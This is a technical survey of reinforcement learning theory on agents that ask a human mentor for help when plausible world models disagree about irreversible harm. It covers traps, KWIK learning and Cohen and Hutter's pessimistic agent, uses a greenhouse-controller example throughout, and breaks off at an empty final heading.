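# Deferring to a human mentor when plausible world models disagree about harm

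## Why an agent facing irreversible mistakes needs someone to ask

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to behave from the rewards that follow its actions. Most of the mathematical theory assumes that the program can recover from any mistake. A smaller body of work drops that assumption and gives the program a mentor, either a trusted person or a policy already known to be safe, that chooses an action when asked. The program acts alone when every model of the world that remains plausible predicts an acceptable result, and otherwise asks the mentor.

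### The agent and its world models

At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations, and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that turns a history into the next action, or into probabilities for the next action. For example, a machine that runs a greenhouse while the owner is away can open a vent or turn on the water. It observes thermometer readings, and its reward is a daily score for the health of the plants. "Water whenever the soil has been dry for two days" is a policy.

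Much of this literature lets everything depend on the whole history, not just the current state. Cohen and Hutter (2020) explain in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that history matters because the exact same state rarely recurs in a complex environment, and an action that was safe last time may not be safe now if the environment has changed.

A world model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the action. One world model of the greenhouse predicts that opening the vent at night cools the air by two degrees, while another predicts that it lets in the frost. The agent's hypothesis class is the set of world models it can consider, and may also include policies or models of the mentor. The agent starts with a prior weight on each hypothesis, its probability before any data, and updates it to a posterior weight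 by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A hypothesis with a prior weight of zero therefore stays at zero whatever the evidence. If two models start at one half each, and they gave last night's thermometer reading probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their posterior weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

To compare policies, the agent needs to weigh early rewards against late ones. It does this with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now, much as the owner may care more about this month's tomatoes than next year's. The value of a policy in a given world model is its expected discounted total of rewards, multiplied by 1 − γ to keep it between 0 and 1.

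Regret is the gap between what the agent achieves and what a reference policy would have achieved. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) measures regret against the best possible policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) measures it against the mentor, with mentor and agent starting from the same state. In the greenhouse, regret against the mentor is the shortfall from what an experienced gardener would have harvested from the same seedlings. Theorists usually aim for sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step approaches zero.

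A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost. If an agent controlling the vents in a greenhouse lets in frost for one night, the plants die, and controlling the vents better afterward won't revive them. Traps may rule out sublinear regret, because a single wrong step adds regret at every later step.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) describes a pair of environments in which the agent's first action, 0 or 1, determines every later reward. In one environment, 0 leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 on every later step, and 1 leads to "hell", a reward of 0 on every later step. In the other, the two actions have the opposite effects. The agent has to choose before it has observed anything that distinguishes the environments.

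Over T steps, an agent that knows which environment it is in earns a total reward of T. A deterministic policy makes the same first choice in both environments, so it earns nothing in one of them. Randomizing helps only partly. If the agent picks action 1 with probability p, its expected loss is pT in one environment and (1 − p)T in the other, and the larger of these is at least T/2. Any algorithm's regret therefore grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments. Kosoy reaches the same conclusion with a nearly identical pair. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and point out that the agent cannot ignore an untried action, because it could lead to paradise, but cannot safely try it either.

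A good prior does not remove this problem. It lets the agent calculate instead of guessing blindly, but the calculation rests on weights that somebody chose before there was any evidence. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) start with any policy that is optimal under some prior of the very broad kind they study. They construct an environment in which the policy's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, then build another, equally broad prior that puts nearly all its weight on that environment. Under this second prior, the policy scores close to zero, while the best available score is close to one.

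An agent that can safely wait can sometimes do without a mentor. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that, on each of T rounds, may "abstain" for a certain reward of 0 or "commit" to a ready-made policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They assume that similar inputs bring similar rewards and that committing is beneficial in familiar conditions. If the inputs come from one fixed distribution, their cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret without a mentor. But if every input lies far from the familiar ones, they prove that no algorithm can, because a single trial may lose an amount proportional to T, while never trying may forgo a reward of 1 on every round. Abstaining keeps the agent safe but doesn't show it what it is missing. It also relies on outside knowledge, since somebody had to establish that doing nothing is harmless,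 which is not true for a car in motorway traffic.

### Why trying everything fails

Agents usually respond to ignorance by experimenting. Theorists usually justify this by resetting the agent at intervals or by assuming that it can get from any state to any other. A subtler approach is to judge the agent only against the best it could do from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) formalized this in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, where an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position goes to zero. The weak version requires only that the average gap go to zero. This standard is so low that an agent stuck in a trap meets it, because no policy could do better from there.

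Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this low standard is ruinous when the class contains every computable environment. They show in their central lemma, "Try Everything", that if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out any given computable plan of finite length from that situation infinitely often. Their one assumption, "No Heaven", is that the true environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever.

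The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries a plan ten times and never again. Consider a decoy environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh trial and gives the maximum reward from then on. Because the agent never makes the eleventh trial, it receives the same data in both environments and behaves the same way in both. In the decoy, it therefore falls short of the best available value by a fixed margin whenever it could try the plan again. This contradicts the guarantee, because the decoy is a computable environment. So the agent must make the eleventh trial, and by the same argument the twelfth.

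An agent that keeps trying a plan that would destroy it with probability at least ε each time will almost certainly be destroyed eventually, because its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 1%, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. The theorem shows that any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that recognisable opportunities to bring it about eventually stop coming. When the event is the agent's own destruction, this gives the result in the paper's title, that the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

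This result holds in the limit and doesn't specify when the fatal experiment will happen. An agent can also escape it by giving up asymptotic optimality. AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, which maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring altogether. In a small example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. A second action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the prior assigns probability ½ to the latter. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the very start is worthwhile, because doing so has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for playing safe. After a failed trial at step 100, the chance that the second action will ever give a reward has dropped to 1 in 103, and another trial is no longer worth the reward the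 agent would give up.

They regard such behaviour as reasonable, and one of them faced the problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. The theorem does not apply to an agent that stops exploring, but such an agent has no assurance that its prior kept it out of traps before it stopped, and it may never learn strategies that any competent person could have shown it. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, conclude that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own and needs some form of external guidance.

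### Asking instead of trying

An agent can solve the Heaven or Hell problem with a single query to a mentor who knows which action leads to heaven. Kosoy considers a human a natural choice of mentor because avoiding traps takes prior knowledge, and for any task that a person can do, somebody already has that knowledge. It tends to be complex and partly intuitive, so consulting the person is easier than writing it down. Ebtekar and Cohen's method requires the mentor to know a safe action, but not to recognise every danger.

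The basic rule in this family of proposals is that the agent acts when the plausible hypotheses agree that the action is safe, and otherwise queries the mentor. Kosoy's algorithm follows this rule closely. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each pairing a world model with a model of the mentor, and discards any whose probability falls below a threshold. Before taking an action, it checks the remaining hypotheses and queries if any of them gives the mentor zero probability of taking that action in the present state. The check works because Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe.

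Strict unanimity can work over a short list of hypotheses. Over a rich hypothesis class it paralyses the agent, because for almost any new action, some hypothesis fits all the data so far and predicts ruin. This is the same problem as in the decoy environment, except that the hypothesis there predicts high reward instead of ruin. An agent that waits until no such hypothesis remains will keep asking forever.

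Practical rules therefore replace unanimity with other tests. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent compares an estimate of the reward the mentor could get with a worst-case estimate of the reward it could get by itself. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent defers to a mentor when its predicted value drops below a fixed threshold, and also at random moments that become rarer over time. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help when the current state is too far from any state in which the mentor has shown it the action it is considering. The knows-what-it-knows learning framework does require unanimity, since its learner predicts only when its remaining hypotheses agree.

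### Queries and harm

A rule for when to ask has to keep both the number of queries and the amount of harm small. It is easy to do only one of these. An agent that always asks does no harm that its mentor would not have done, but it saves the mentor no work. If it never asks, it has to guess which actions would do irreversible harm. Plaut and colleagues keep the two objectives separate because it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

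An agent cannot always keep both its rate of querying and its risk of catastrophe low. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in the worst case, an algorithm whose rate of querying falls to zero is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could avoid one with certainty. They also proved that the rate of querying and the excess risk over the mentor's can both go to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary, catastrophe-free setting, and if what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

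The papers also define harm differently, so a bound on harm under one definition does not carry over to the others. In Kosoy's analysis, harm means entering traps, and it shows up as regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell multiply together each step's probability of avoiding irreparable error. They require the total excess risk, not just the average per step, to vanish, because a thousand steps that are each 99.9% safe have only about a 37% chance of avoiding such an error altogether. For Cohen and Hutter, harm is an unprecedented event, meaning one that has never happened in the history and that the agent causes without the mentor. That definition includes harmless novelties as well as disasters, and it offers no protection against the repeat of a disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen use a related definition, limited to events that a short computer program could recognise.

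### Realizability

Asking only when the hypotheses disagree makes sense if one of them is right, an assumption called realizability. In a Bayesian setting, *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines this as the prior giving the true environment at least some probability. Cohen and Hutter assume realizability for the environment and also assume that the mentor's actual policy is among the agent's mentor models. Plaut and colleagues need realizability only for the mentor's policy, and they stress that it implies nothing about how good that policy is.

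Without realizability, the agent's world models can all agree and still be wrong. If every model in the greenhouse machine's class treats the electricity supply as reliable, they will all predict that it is safe to seal the vents and rely on the fan, and the machine will have no reason to ask. Bayesian updating cannot correct this, because a model outside the class has zero weight and no observation can raise it. A very large class is less likely to omit the true model. Cohen and Hutter suggest the set of all world models that a computer program can approximate, which they consider large enough to make the realizability assumption innocuous. However, no computer can calculate exact posterior weights over that set, and a class small enough to compute with is more likely to omit the true model.

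## Predicting only when the remaining hypotheses agree

The rule of asking when hypotheses disagree is easiest to analyse in a setting without actions, where a learner answers a series of questions and may reply "I don't know" to any. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) named this KWIK learning in *Knows What It Knows*. They designed it with reinforcement learning in mind, where an agent's choices determine which data it sees next, so a confident error can keep the agent from seeing the evidence that would correct it.

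In their opening example, an agent repeatedly crosses a small network and looks for the path with the lowest total cost. Each link has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights the agent doesn't know. On its first trip, the agent learns that links with features [1, 1, 1] cost 3 and a link with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. By subtraction, a link with features [0, 1, 1] must cost 2, whatever the weights are. A link with features [0, 0, 1] could still cost anything. An agent that fitted one set of weights to the data might choose 1, 1 and 1, predict a cost of 1 for that last link, and never try the path that contains it. The link's true cost is 0, and that path has the lowest total cost.

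### The protocol

The learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class, an accuracy parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ. The environment secretly picks one hypothesis from the class as the target. Each round then has the same steps:

1. The environment picks an input, which may be the most awkward one possible.
2. The learner either predicts the output or abstains by reporting "I don't know".
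3. If the learner predicts, its prediction must be within ε of the truth. A single prediction outside that margin makes the whole run a failure.
4. If the learner abstains, it observes the output, or a noisy sample of it.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for example, a learner that forecasts the chance of frost must have at least a 99% chance of never being off by more than five percentage points. A KWIK bound B(ε, δ) limits the total number of abstentions, however long the run lasts. Ideally, it grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the class. Without such a limit, a learner could satisfy the accuracy requirement by never predicting.

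KWIK learning combines the accuracy requirement of "probably approximately correct" learning with the arbitrary inputs of mistake-bound learning, two older standards. In the first, the learner studies labelled examples drawn from a fixed distribution and must then answer accurately on new ones from the same distribution. In the second, the inputs can come in any order, but the learner must answer every time, and the theory gives a limit on how often it is wrong. An agent has to handle arbitrary inputs because its own actions change what it encounters, so its data rarely come from a fixed distribution.

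### Eliminating hypotheses

Suppose the class contains K hypotheses and the outputs are free of noise. The learner starts with a list of all K hypotheses. For each input, it works out what every hypothesis still on the list predicts. If they all agree, it gives that prediction. Otherwise it abstains, observes the correct output, and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

The learner never deletes the target, because the target never conflicts with an observation. So when the remaining hypotheses all agree, they agree with the target, and the prediction is correct. When they disagree, the learner abstains, and the observation removes at least one hypothesis because they can't all be right. The learner starts with K hypotheses and always keeps the target, so it abstains at most K − 1 times.

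Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar that has n regular patrons. One is an instigator and another is a peacemaker, and a fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. The owner doesn't know who these two are, but he sees who has come in and wants to predict whether there will be a fight. If he only memorises what happened with each group, he may have to abstain once for each of the 2^n possible groups. But there are only n(n − 1) ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker. With 20 patrons, memorising could take 1,048,576 abstentions, while elimination takes at most 379.

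With three patrons, Ann, Bo and Cy, there are six hypotheses. If all three come in, the peacemaker must be among them, so every hypothesis predicts a quiet night and the owner can predict one even on his first evening. If only Ann and Bo come, the two hypotheses that make Cy the peacemaker predict a fight and the other four do not, so the owner abstains. If a fight breaks out, only those two hypotheses survive, and they differ over whether Ann or Bo is the instigator. The owner abstains again when Ann comes in alone, and from the outcome he learns which of them it is. He has abstained twice, out of a possible five times.

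A few abstentions can be enough even when the class is infinite. The network example has infinitely many possible sets of weights but needs only three abstentions, because each one determines another independent combination of the weights. Elimination also requires computation that the bound does not count. Balsubramani (2015) points out in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that storing every surviving hypothesis can take an exponential amount of memory.

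### Noisy outcomes

When outcomes are random, a hypothesis only gives their probabilities, so a single observation usually doesn't rule out any hypothesis. For example, rain doesn't refute a forecast that gave it a 30% chance.

The simplest noisy problem is to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. The learner abstains for the first (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) tosses, then reports the fraction that landed heads. With δ = 0.05, this takes 185 tosses for ε = 0.1 and 18,445 for ε = 0.01. Greater accuracy requires many more tosses because the number grows with the square of 1/ε, whereas it grows only logarithmically with 1/δ as the required confidence increases.

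Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, consider several competing hypotheses. They imagine a newcomer to a town with K weather forecasters, one of whom always gives the true chance of rain. Counting how often it rains in given conditions would work only if the same conditions came back many times, so the newcomer compares the forecasters' squared errors, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. If the true chance of rain is q, a forecaster who wrongly says p has a squared error that is larger than the accurate forecaster's by (p − q)² on average.

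Suppose the right forecaster gives rain a probability of q = 0.5 and the wrong one gives it p = 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.49 on a rainy day, and 0.25 and 0.09 on a dry day. The wrong forecaster therefore does better on dry days, which are half of all days, and the right forecaster's average advantage of 0.04 becomes visible only over many days.

Their algorithm predicts the midpoint of the highest and lowest remaining forecasts if all of them are within ε of each other. Otherwise it abstains, observes the weather, and updates a running comparison for every pair of forecasters whose forecasts differ by at least ε/2. Once a pair has been compared on the order of (1/ε²) ln(K/δ) times, the algorithm drops the forecaster with the larger total error. It may have to drop K − 1 forecasters, so it abstains on the order of (K/ε²) ln(K/δ) times.

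Diuk and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, because the inputs can arrive in an order that forces the learner to eliminate the wrong forecasters one by one. With 1,000 forecasters, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 990,000, ignoring the constant factor. Without noise, it would be 999.

A Bayesian learner can also use posterior weights to decide which models to rule out. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives a rule for this. If there are K models with equal prior weights, the rule amounts to dropping a model once its posterior weight falls below δ/K. The remaining models form a credible set. The true model stays in this set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, because the weighted average of all the models is unlikely ever to assign the data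 more than 1/δ times the probability that the true model does.

The learner can use that weighted average as its prediction. It can't compute the prediction's true error, but it can compute the largest gap between the average and any model in the credible set. The true error is no larger than this gap as long as the true model is in the set. For equal prior weights, their theorem limits the sum of these gaps over all time to 10K ln(K/δ), again with probability at least 1 − δ. The gap can therefore exceed any fixed threshold only a limited number of times. Because the gap is a squared distance between probability distributions, the threshold has to shrink in proportion to ε², so the limit again has the form (K/ε²) ln(K/δ).

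### The price of never being wrong

A bound of K − 1 can be large, because K can grow exponentially with the number of features that describe an input. For example, n yes-or-no features give 2^n possible inputs, and a class can have one hypothesis for each input, which labels that input positive and all the others negative. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) compares two learners on this class. An ordinary learner answers "negative" until its first mistake, which reveals the positive input.

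A KWIK learner can't do this, because any input it has not yet seen might be the positive one. It has to abstain on each new input, and if the positive one comes last, it abstains 2^n − 1 times. With 20 features, that is 1,048,575 abstentions, compared with one mistake.

Other simple classes, such as rules that require several conditions to hold at once, show a similar gap. For these rules, Li and colleagues report that an ordinary learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times. An ordinary learner never has to make more mistakes than a KWIK learner makes abstentions, because a KWIK learner can guess whenever it would have abstained, and each guess adds at most one mistake.

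The ordinary learner's low number of mistakes is less reassuring, though, for an agent that must avoid disasters. Suppose the positive input is the one combination of settings that destroys the greenhouse. A learner that answers "harmless" every time makes only one mistake, which is failing to predict the greenhouse's destruction.

### Allowing a few mistakes

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK learning as an extreme case in which a mistake has infinite loss and an abstention has finite loss. Sayedi and colleagues relax this by allowing a fixed number of mistakes, m. Their learner also sees the correct answer after every round, whether or not it abstained.

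If the learner is allowed one mistake, it counts the hypotheses on each side whenever the remaining ones disagree. It predicts with the majority if the minority has fewer than √K members, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention removes at least √K hypotheses, so there can be at most √K abstentions before the first mistake. The mistake leaves only the minority, which has fewer than √K members, so ordinary elimination needs at most √K more abstentions. The total is at most 2√K, and adjusting the threshold during learning lowers this bound to about √(2K).

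If the learner is allowed m mistakes, the bound on abstentions is (m + 1)K^(1/(m+1)). With a million hypotheses, the bound falls from 999,999 when no mistakes are allowed to 2,000 with one mistake, 300 with two and 60 with five. A learner allowed 20 mistakes never has to abstain, because it can follow the majority and halve the list each time it is wrong. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with only one egg has to try every floor in turn, but a second egg lets them skip floors and risk breaking the first.

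The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not which ones. This is acceptable in spam filtering, where all mistakes are about equally bad. But if one possible mistake leads into a trap, the agent may be ruined even when the bound allows only one mistake.

Counting hypotheses also gives only an upper limit, since some large classes are easy to learn. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) defines the exact number for any class. The ordinary Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner if the learner must always answer. To calculate it, one draws the adversary's plan as a branching tree of inputs in which every path is consistent with some hypothesis. The extended dimension allows the learner up to m mistakes and counts the rounds on which the adversary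 can force the learner to err or abstain.

When the remaining hypotheses disagree, the algorithm calculates, for each possible reply ("yes", "no" or "I don't know"), the largest number of errors and abstentions that could still follow if that reply turned out badly. It then picks the reply with the smallest number. No deterministic learner has a better worst case. For a million rules of the form "positive up to this point, negative beyond it", the worst-case number is exactly 999,999 with no mistakes allowed and 1,413 with one, so allowing one mistake does give the square-root reduction.

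Their method also covers infinite classes, where allowing a few mistakes may not help. For example, if each rule marks at most five of infinitely many inputs as exceptional, a learner allowed four mistakes may have to abstain without limit. A learner allowed five never needs to abstain, because it can treat every input as unexceptional.

### When every hypothesis is slightly wrong

Elimination relies throughout on realizability, the assumption that the target is in the hypothesis class. If it isn't, the learner may eliminate every hypothesis, which would reveal the problem, but the remaining hypotheses may instead agree on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

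Zhang and Chaudhuri study a mild version, in which some hypothesis in the class is right except on at most l inputs. They prove that if the learner is allowed fewer than l mistakes, there is a class with one hypothesis for which no finite number of abstentions is enough. When l is 1, for example, such a learner may never be wrong, but any new input could be the exception, so it can't safely predict from its only hypothesis on an input it hasn't seen.

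If the budget m is at least l and the class is finite, the number of errors and abstentions is at most e(m + 1)K^(1/(m+1−l)), where e is about 2.72. In effect, l of the allowed mistakes cover the flaws of the best hypothesis, and only the rest reduce abstentions. With a million hypotheses, two allowed mistakes and one possible exception, the bound is about 8,155 errors and abstentions, compared with 300 abstentions when the target is in the class.

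In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relax the assumption differently, by letting the learner's best model approximate the environment with some error. They show that an efficient learner of this kind still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, though learning can become substantially slower, even in simple problems. This makes the theory usable with imperfect models, but it no longer guarantees that every prediction is as accurate as the user asked.

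### From predicting to acting

In reinforcement learning, a KWIK learner predicts what each action will do, and the agent plans with those predictions. If there are S states and A actions, the learner can treat every combination of state, action and next state as a separate coin with an unknown bias. Li and colleagues derive a bound of order (S²A/ε²) ln(SA/δ) on the number of times this learner abstains. The bound doesn't specify how the agent should act when its learner abstains, and most KWIK agents seek out the uncertain actions instead of asking a mentor about them.

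*Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) describes the usual construction. The agent plans as though any action with an unknown result led to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. This optimism leads it to try actions whose results it can't predict. The KWIK bound limits how many times it can fail to predict a result, so it takes only a polynomial number of clearly suboptimal steps.

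Diuk and colleagues tested this approach in a simulated network of eight computers. Each computer was more likely to crash when its neighbours were down, and the agent could reboot one machine at a time. The agent did not know which machines affected which, so it treated each possible set of influences as a separate forecaster. It worked out the influences much faster than an earlier algorithm. In a stock-trading simulation, it did about as well as an agent that knew the structure from the start. But a rebooted computer in the network always came back, so the agent lost only some time and reward when it tried an unwise experiment.

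In the greenhouse, an agent with the same optimism would open the vent on the first freezing night because it couldn't predict the outcome. The efficiency theorem would still hold after the plants died because, like asymptotic optimality, it compares the agent only with the best policy from the states the agent visits.

Walsh and colleagues give their agent a teacher mainly to save time. Before each episode, the agent announces how much reward it expects. The teacher demonstrates the task only if the teacher's own policy would earn sufficiently more than that. A demonstration can save a lot of work, such as the 2^n attempts the agent might need to open a lock with n switches. But if the agent is overconfident, the teacher doesn't demonstrate and lets it learn from its mistakes. Walsh and colleagues consider the teacher's time far more valuable than the agent's steps, which makes sense when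 every episode starts afresh.

An agent could instead ask a mentor whenever the learner outputs "I don't know." The KWIK guarantee would then cover the accuracy of the agent's predictions, but not whether the predicted outcomes are acceptable. If all the remaining hypotheses agree that opening the vent will kill the plants, the learner would be right to predict it, but the agent would still need a separate rule for rejecting the action.

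Accuracy to within ε is also a weak guarantee when harm is irreversible. With ε = 0.01, the learner may predict zero risk for an action that kills the plants one time in a hundred. To keep the total risk low over T steps, ε has to be well below 1/T, but then (K/ε²) ln(K/δ) is larger than T², so the bound no longer rules out a query at every step. Distinguishing a small risk from zero takes fewer observations, on the order of 1/ε, but that is still more than T.

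Replacing abstentions with queries also undermines the counting argument behind K − 1. Balsubramani describes an abstention as a disguised request for a label, and in the KWIK protocol the learner always gets the answer after abstaining. But a mentor chooses an action, and the agent sees only what follows from that action. Suppose the greenhouse machine's world models disagree about what happens if the vent opens at night, and the gardener keeps it shut. If the thermometer readings fit all the models equally well, the machine deletes none of them and has to ask again the next night. It has learned only that the gardener keeps the vent shut on such nights, so a query bound has to account for what the agent learns about its mentor as well as about the world.

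## The pessimistic agent: how it chooses actions and when it asks

An agent that queries its mentor whenever its hypotheses disagree still needs a way to reject actions that it predicts will turn out badly, and it may ask forever about an action the mentor never takes. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent addresses both problems. It judges each policy by the worst result any leading world model predicts, and it usually asks only when the mentor might earn more than that worst case.

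The pessimistic agent can consider any countable set of world models, meaning one whose models can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Such a list will usually include some model that fits the data and predicts ruin, so the agent ignores the least probable models.

### Planning for the worst case

A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent does the following:

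1. It updates the posterior weight of every world model and ranks the models from most to least probable.
2. Starting from the top, it collects models until their combined weight exceeds β. These models are its credible set.
3. For each policy, it works out the value in every model in the credible set and keeps the lowest one.
4. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

The agent picks the policy π that maximises min V(π, ν), where V(π, ν) is the value of π in world model ν and the minimum is over the credible set. The weights of all the models sum to 1, so the total weight of the set always reaches β after a finite number of models. A higher β can only add models to the set, so it can only lower the worst-case value.

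Cohen and Hutter adapted this rule from an optimistic agent by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, which judges each policy by its best case so that it will explore. They also mention experiments in which Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism, or planning for the worst possible return, did more harm than good.

Suppose the greenhouse machine has three world models and two options on a freezing night. It can open the vent to dry the air, which it has never done in such weather, or keep the vent shut as usual.

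| World model | Posterior weight | Value of opening the vent (new) | Value of keeping it shut (familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.95, the credible set consists of models A and B, because A's weight alone is too low and their combined weight is 0.98. The worst case is 0.8 for opening the vent and 0.5 for keeping it shut, so the machine opens it. With β = 0.99, a weight of 0.98 is too low, so the set must also include C. The worst case for opening the vent then drops to 0, and the machine keeps it shut.

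An ordinary Bayesian agent would average over the models instead. It would open the vent, because doing so has an average value of 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.874. Model C can lower this average only slightly because its weight is small. For the pessimistic agent, C's weight determines only whether C is in the credible set, so once included, C has the same effect at 2% as it would at 40%.

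New evidence can remove C from the set again. If A and B gave last night's thermometer reading a probability of 0.9 and C gave it 0.3, the weights become about 0.912, 0.081 and 0.007. A and B now together exceed 0.99, so the machine opens the vent even with β = 0.99. But if C makes the same predictions as A for every night the vent stays shut, those nights never change the ratio of their weights, and C can stay in the set indefinitely. Cohen and Hutter's theorem on unprecedented events depends on models like C.

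### When the agent asks

The agent also has a set of mentor models, which are policies the mentor might be following. It gives each one a prior weight and updates the weights only when it asks, because those are the only times it sees what the mentor does.

The query rule borrows from Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that draws a world model at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights. It follows the best policy for that model for a while, then draws again. Such an agent could walk into a trap if it drew a model that was wrong about the danger. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses the draw only to decide whether to ask:

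1. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their posterior weights.
2. It calculates X, the value that this mentor model would earn in this world model.
3. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own chosen policy.
4. It draws a random positive margin Z, for example a number between 0 and 2.
5. It asks the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0. Otherwise it acts on its own.

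Suppose β = 0.99, so Y is 0.5, and the machine's mentor models give a 70% chance that the gardener would open the vent and a 30% chance that she would keep it shut. The machine draws "open" together with model A 63% of the time. X is then 0.9, which exceeds Y by 0.4, and the margin is smaller than that gap in 20% of these cases. It draws "open" with model B 5.6% of the time. X then exceeds Y by 0.3, and the margin is smaller than that gap in 15% of these cases. No other draw leads to a query, so the machine asks about 13% of the time. Otherwise it keeps the vent shut without asking.

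With β = 0.95, Y is 0.8, and the chance of asking falls to about 3%. The machine opens the vent on its own about 97% of the time, even though one of its three models predicts ruin.

Under this rule, the machine asks because of the chance that the gardener would do better, and the rule doesn't test whether the models agree. With β = 0.99, the models in the credible set disagree completely about the vent, yet the machine usually doesn't ask, because it has a familiar alternative with a decent worst case. C's prediction of ruin matters only because it lowers Y. The machine may even ask when the whole credible set agrees, because it can draw a world model from outside that set.

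Cohen and Hutter call Y = 0 the zero condition. With β = 0.99, if the heater has failed and C predicts ruin whatever the machine does next, every policy has a worst case of 0 and the machine is certain to ask. A worst case of 0.01 does not meet the condition, so whether the machine asks then depends on the random draws.

The rule also solves the problem of the gardener who never opens the vent on freezing nights. The machine learns that she keeps it shut, and its models agree on what happens when it stays shut. Asking her then has no advantage over the machine's own worst case, so the machine stops asking, even though its models still disagree about opening the vent.

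The agent is an idealisation, but Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it. The algorithm finds the credible set in an infinite list by checking models in order of prior weight. It stops when the leading models would still pass β even if every unchecked model had predicted the data perfectly. It then plans by going through every possible future up to a fixed horizon. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, which gives more than 10^414 futures even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards. Cohen (2023) acknowledges in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* that the agent needs more efficient ways to estimate uncertainty.

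### The two results on performance

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. More precisely, for any fixed margin, however small, the true value of the agent's policy falls short of the mentor's by that margin only a finite number of times. They also prove that the probability that the agent asks its mentor tends to 0.

Both results assume realizability for the environment and the mentor's policy. They also require every true reward to be above some positive minimum, which designers can ensure by scoring the worst possible day as 0.01 instead of 0. The world models may still predict rewards of 0, but the agent never receives one, so the zero condition holds only a finite number of times. In an online introduction to Cohen and Hutter's paper, Cohen notes that violating the minimum-reward requirement would undermine the performance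 results but not the safety results.

Neither result requires the mentor to act well, so a careless mentor sets a low standard. The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, just as it can meet asymptotic optimality. Plaut and colleagues criticise such standards for this reason. Only the separate safety theorem can offer any assurance that the machine will not kill the plants.

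### Why the leading models come to agree

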